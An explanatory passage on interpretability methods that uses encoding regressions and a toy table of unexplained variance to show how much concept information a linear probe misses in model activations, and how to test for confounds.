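The variance that the known features leave unexplained includes noise and any nonlinear effects of those features, as well as any features researchers have missed. Shen and colleagues interpret only the differences between regressions. Even these differences depend on how many numbers describe each feature. Compressing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 cut their measured contribution in wav2vec2 to about 57% of the original.

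Shen and colleagues didn't use encoding probes to test ordinary probes, but the toy model shows how this could work. A researcher could take equal numbers of role-play examples with and without the concept, and predict their activations first from a probe's score alone, then from the score and the true label.

| Probe | UV from the score alone | UV from the score and the label |
|---|---|---|
| Built from stories, format matched | 0.789 | 0.571 |
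| Ceiling probe on role-play | 0.571 | 0.571 |

Adding the label to the ceiling probe's score explains no more of the variance, because the 57% left unexplained is all noise. Adding it to the story-built probe's score lowers unexplained variance (UV) by 0.218, because that score misses much of the information about the concept in the activations.

The regression also shows where the missing information is. The label's weights are (0.8, −0.4, 2, 0), the same direction that remained after deleting the story-built probe's direction. Like a ceiling probe, this calculation needs labelled role-play examples, but it also lets the researcher add suspected confounds, such as format or response length, as predictors. If the label still improves the prediction, the linear effects of those confounds can't fully explain what the probe missed.
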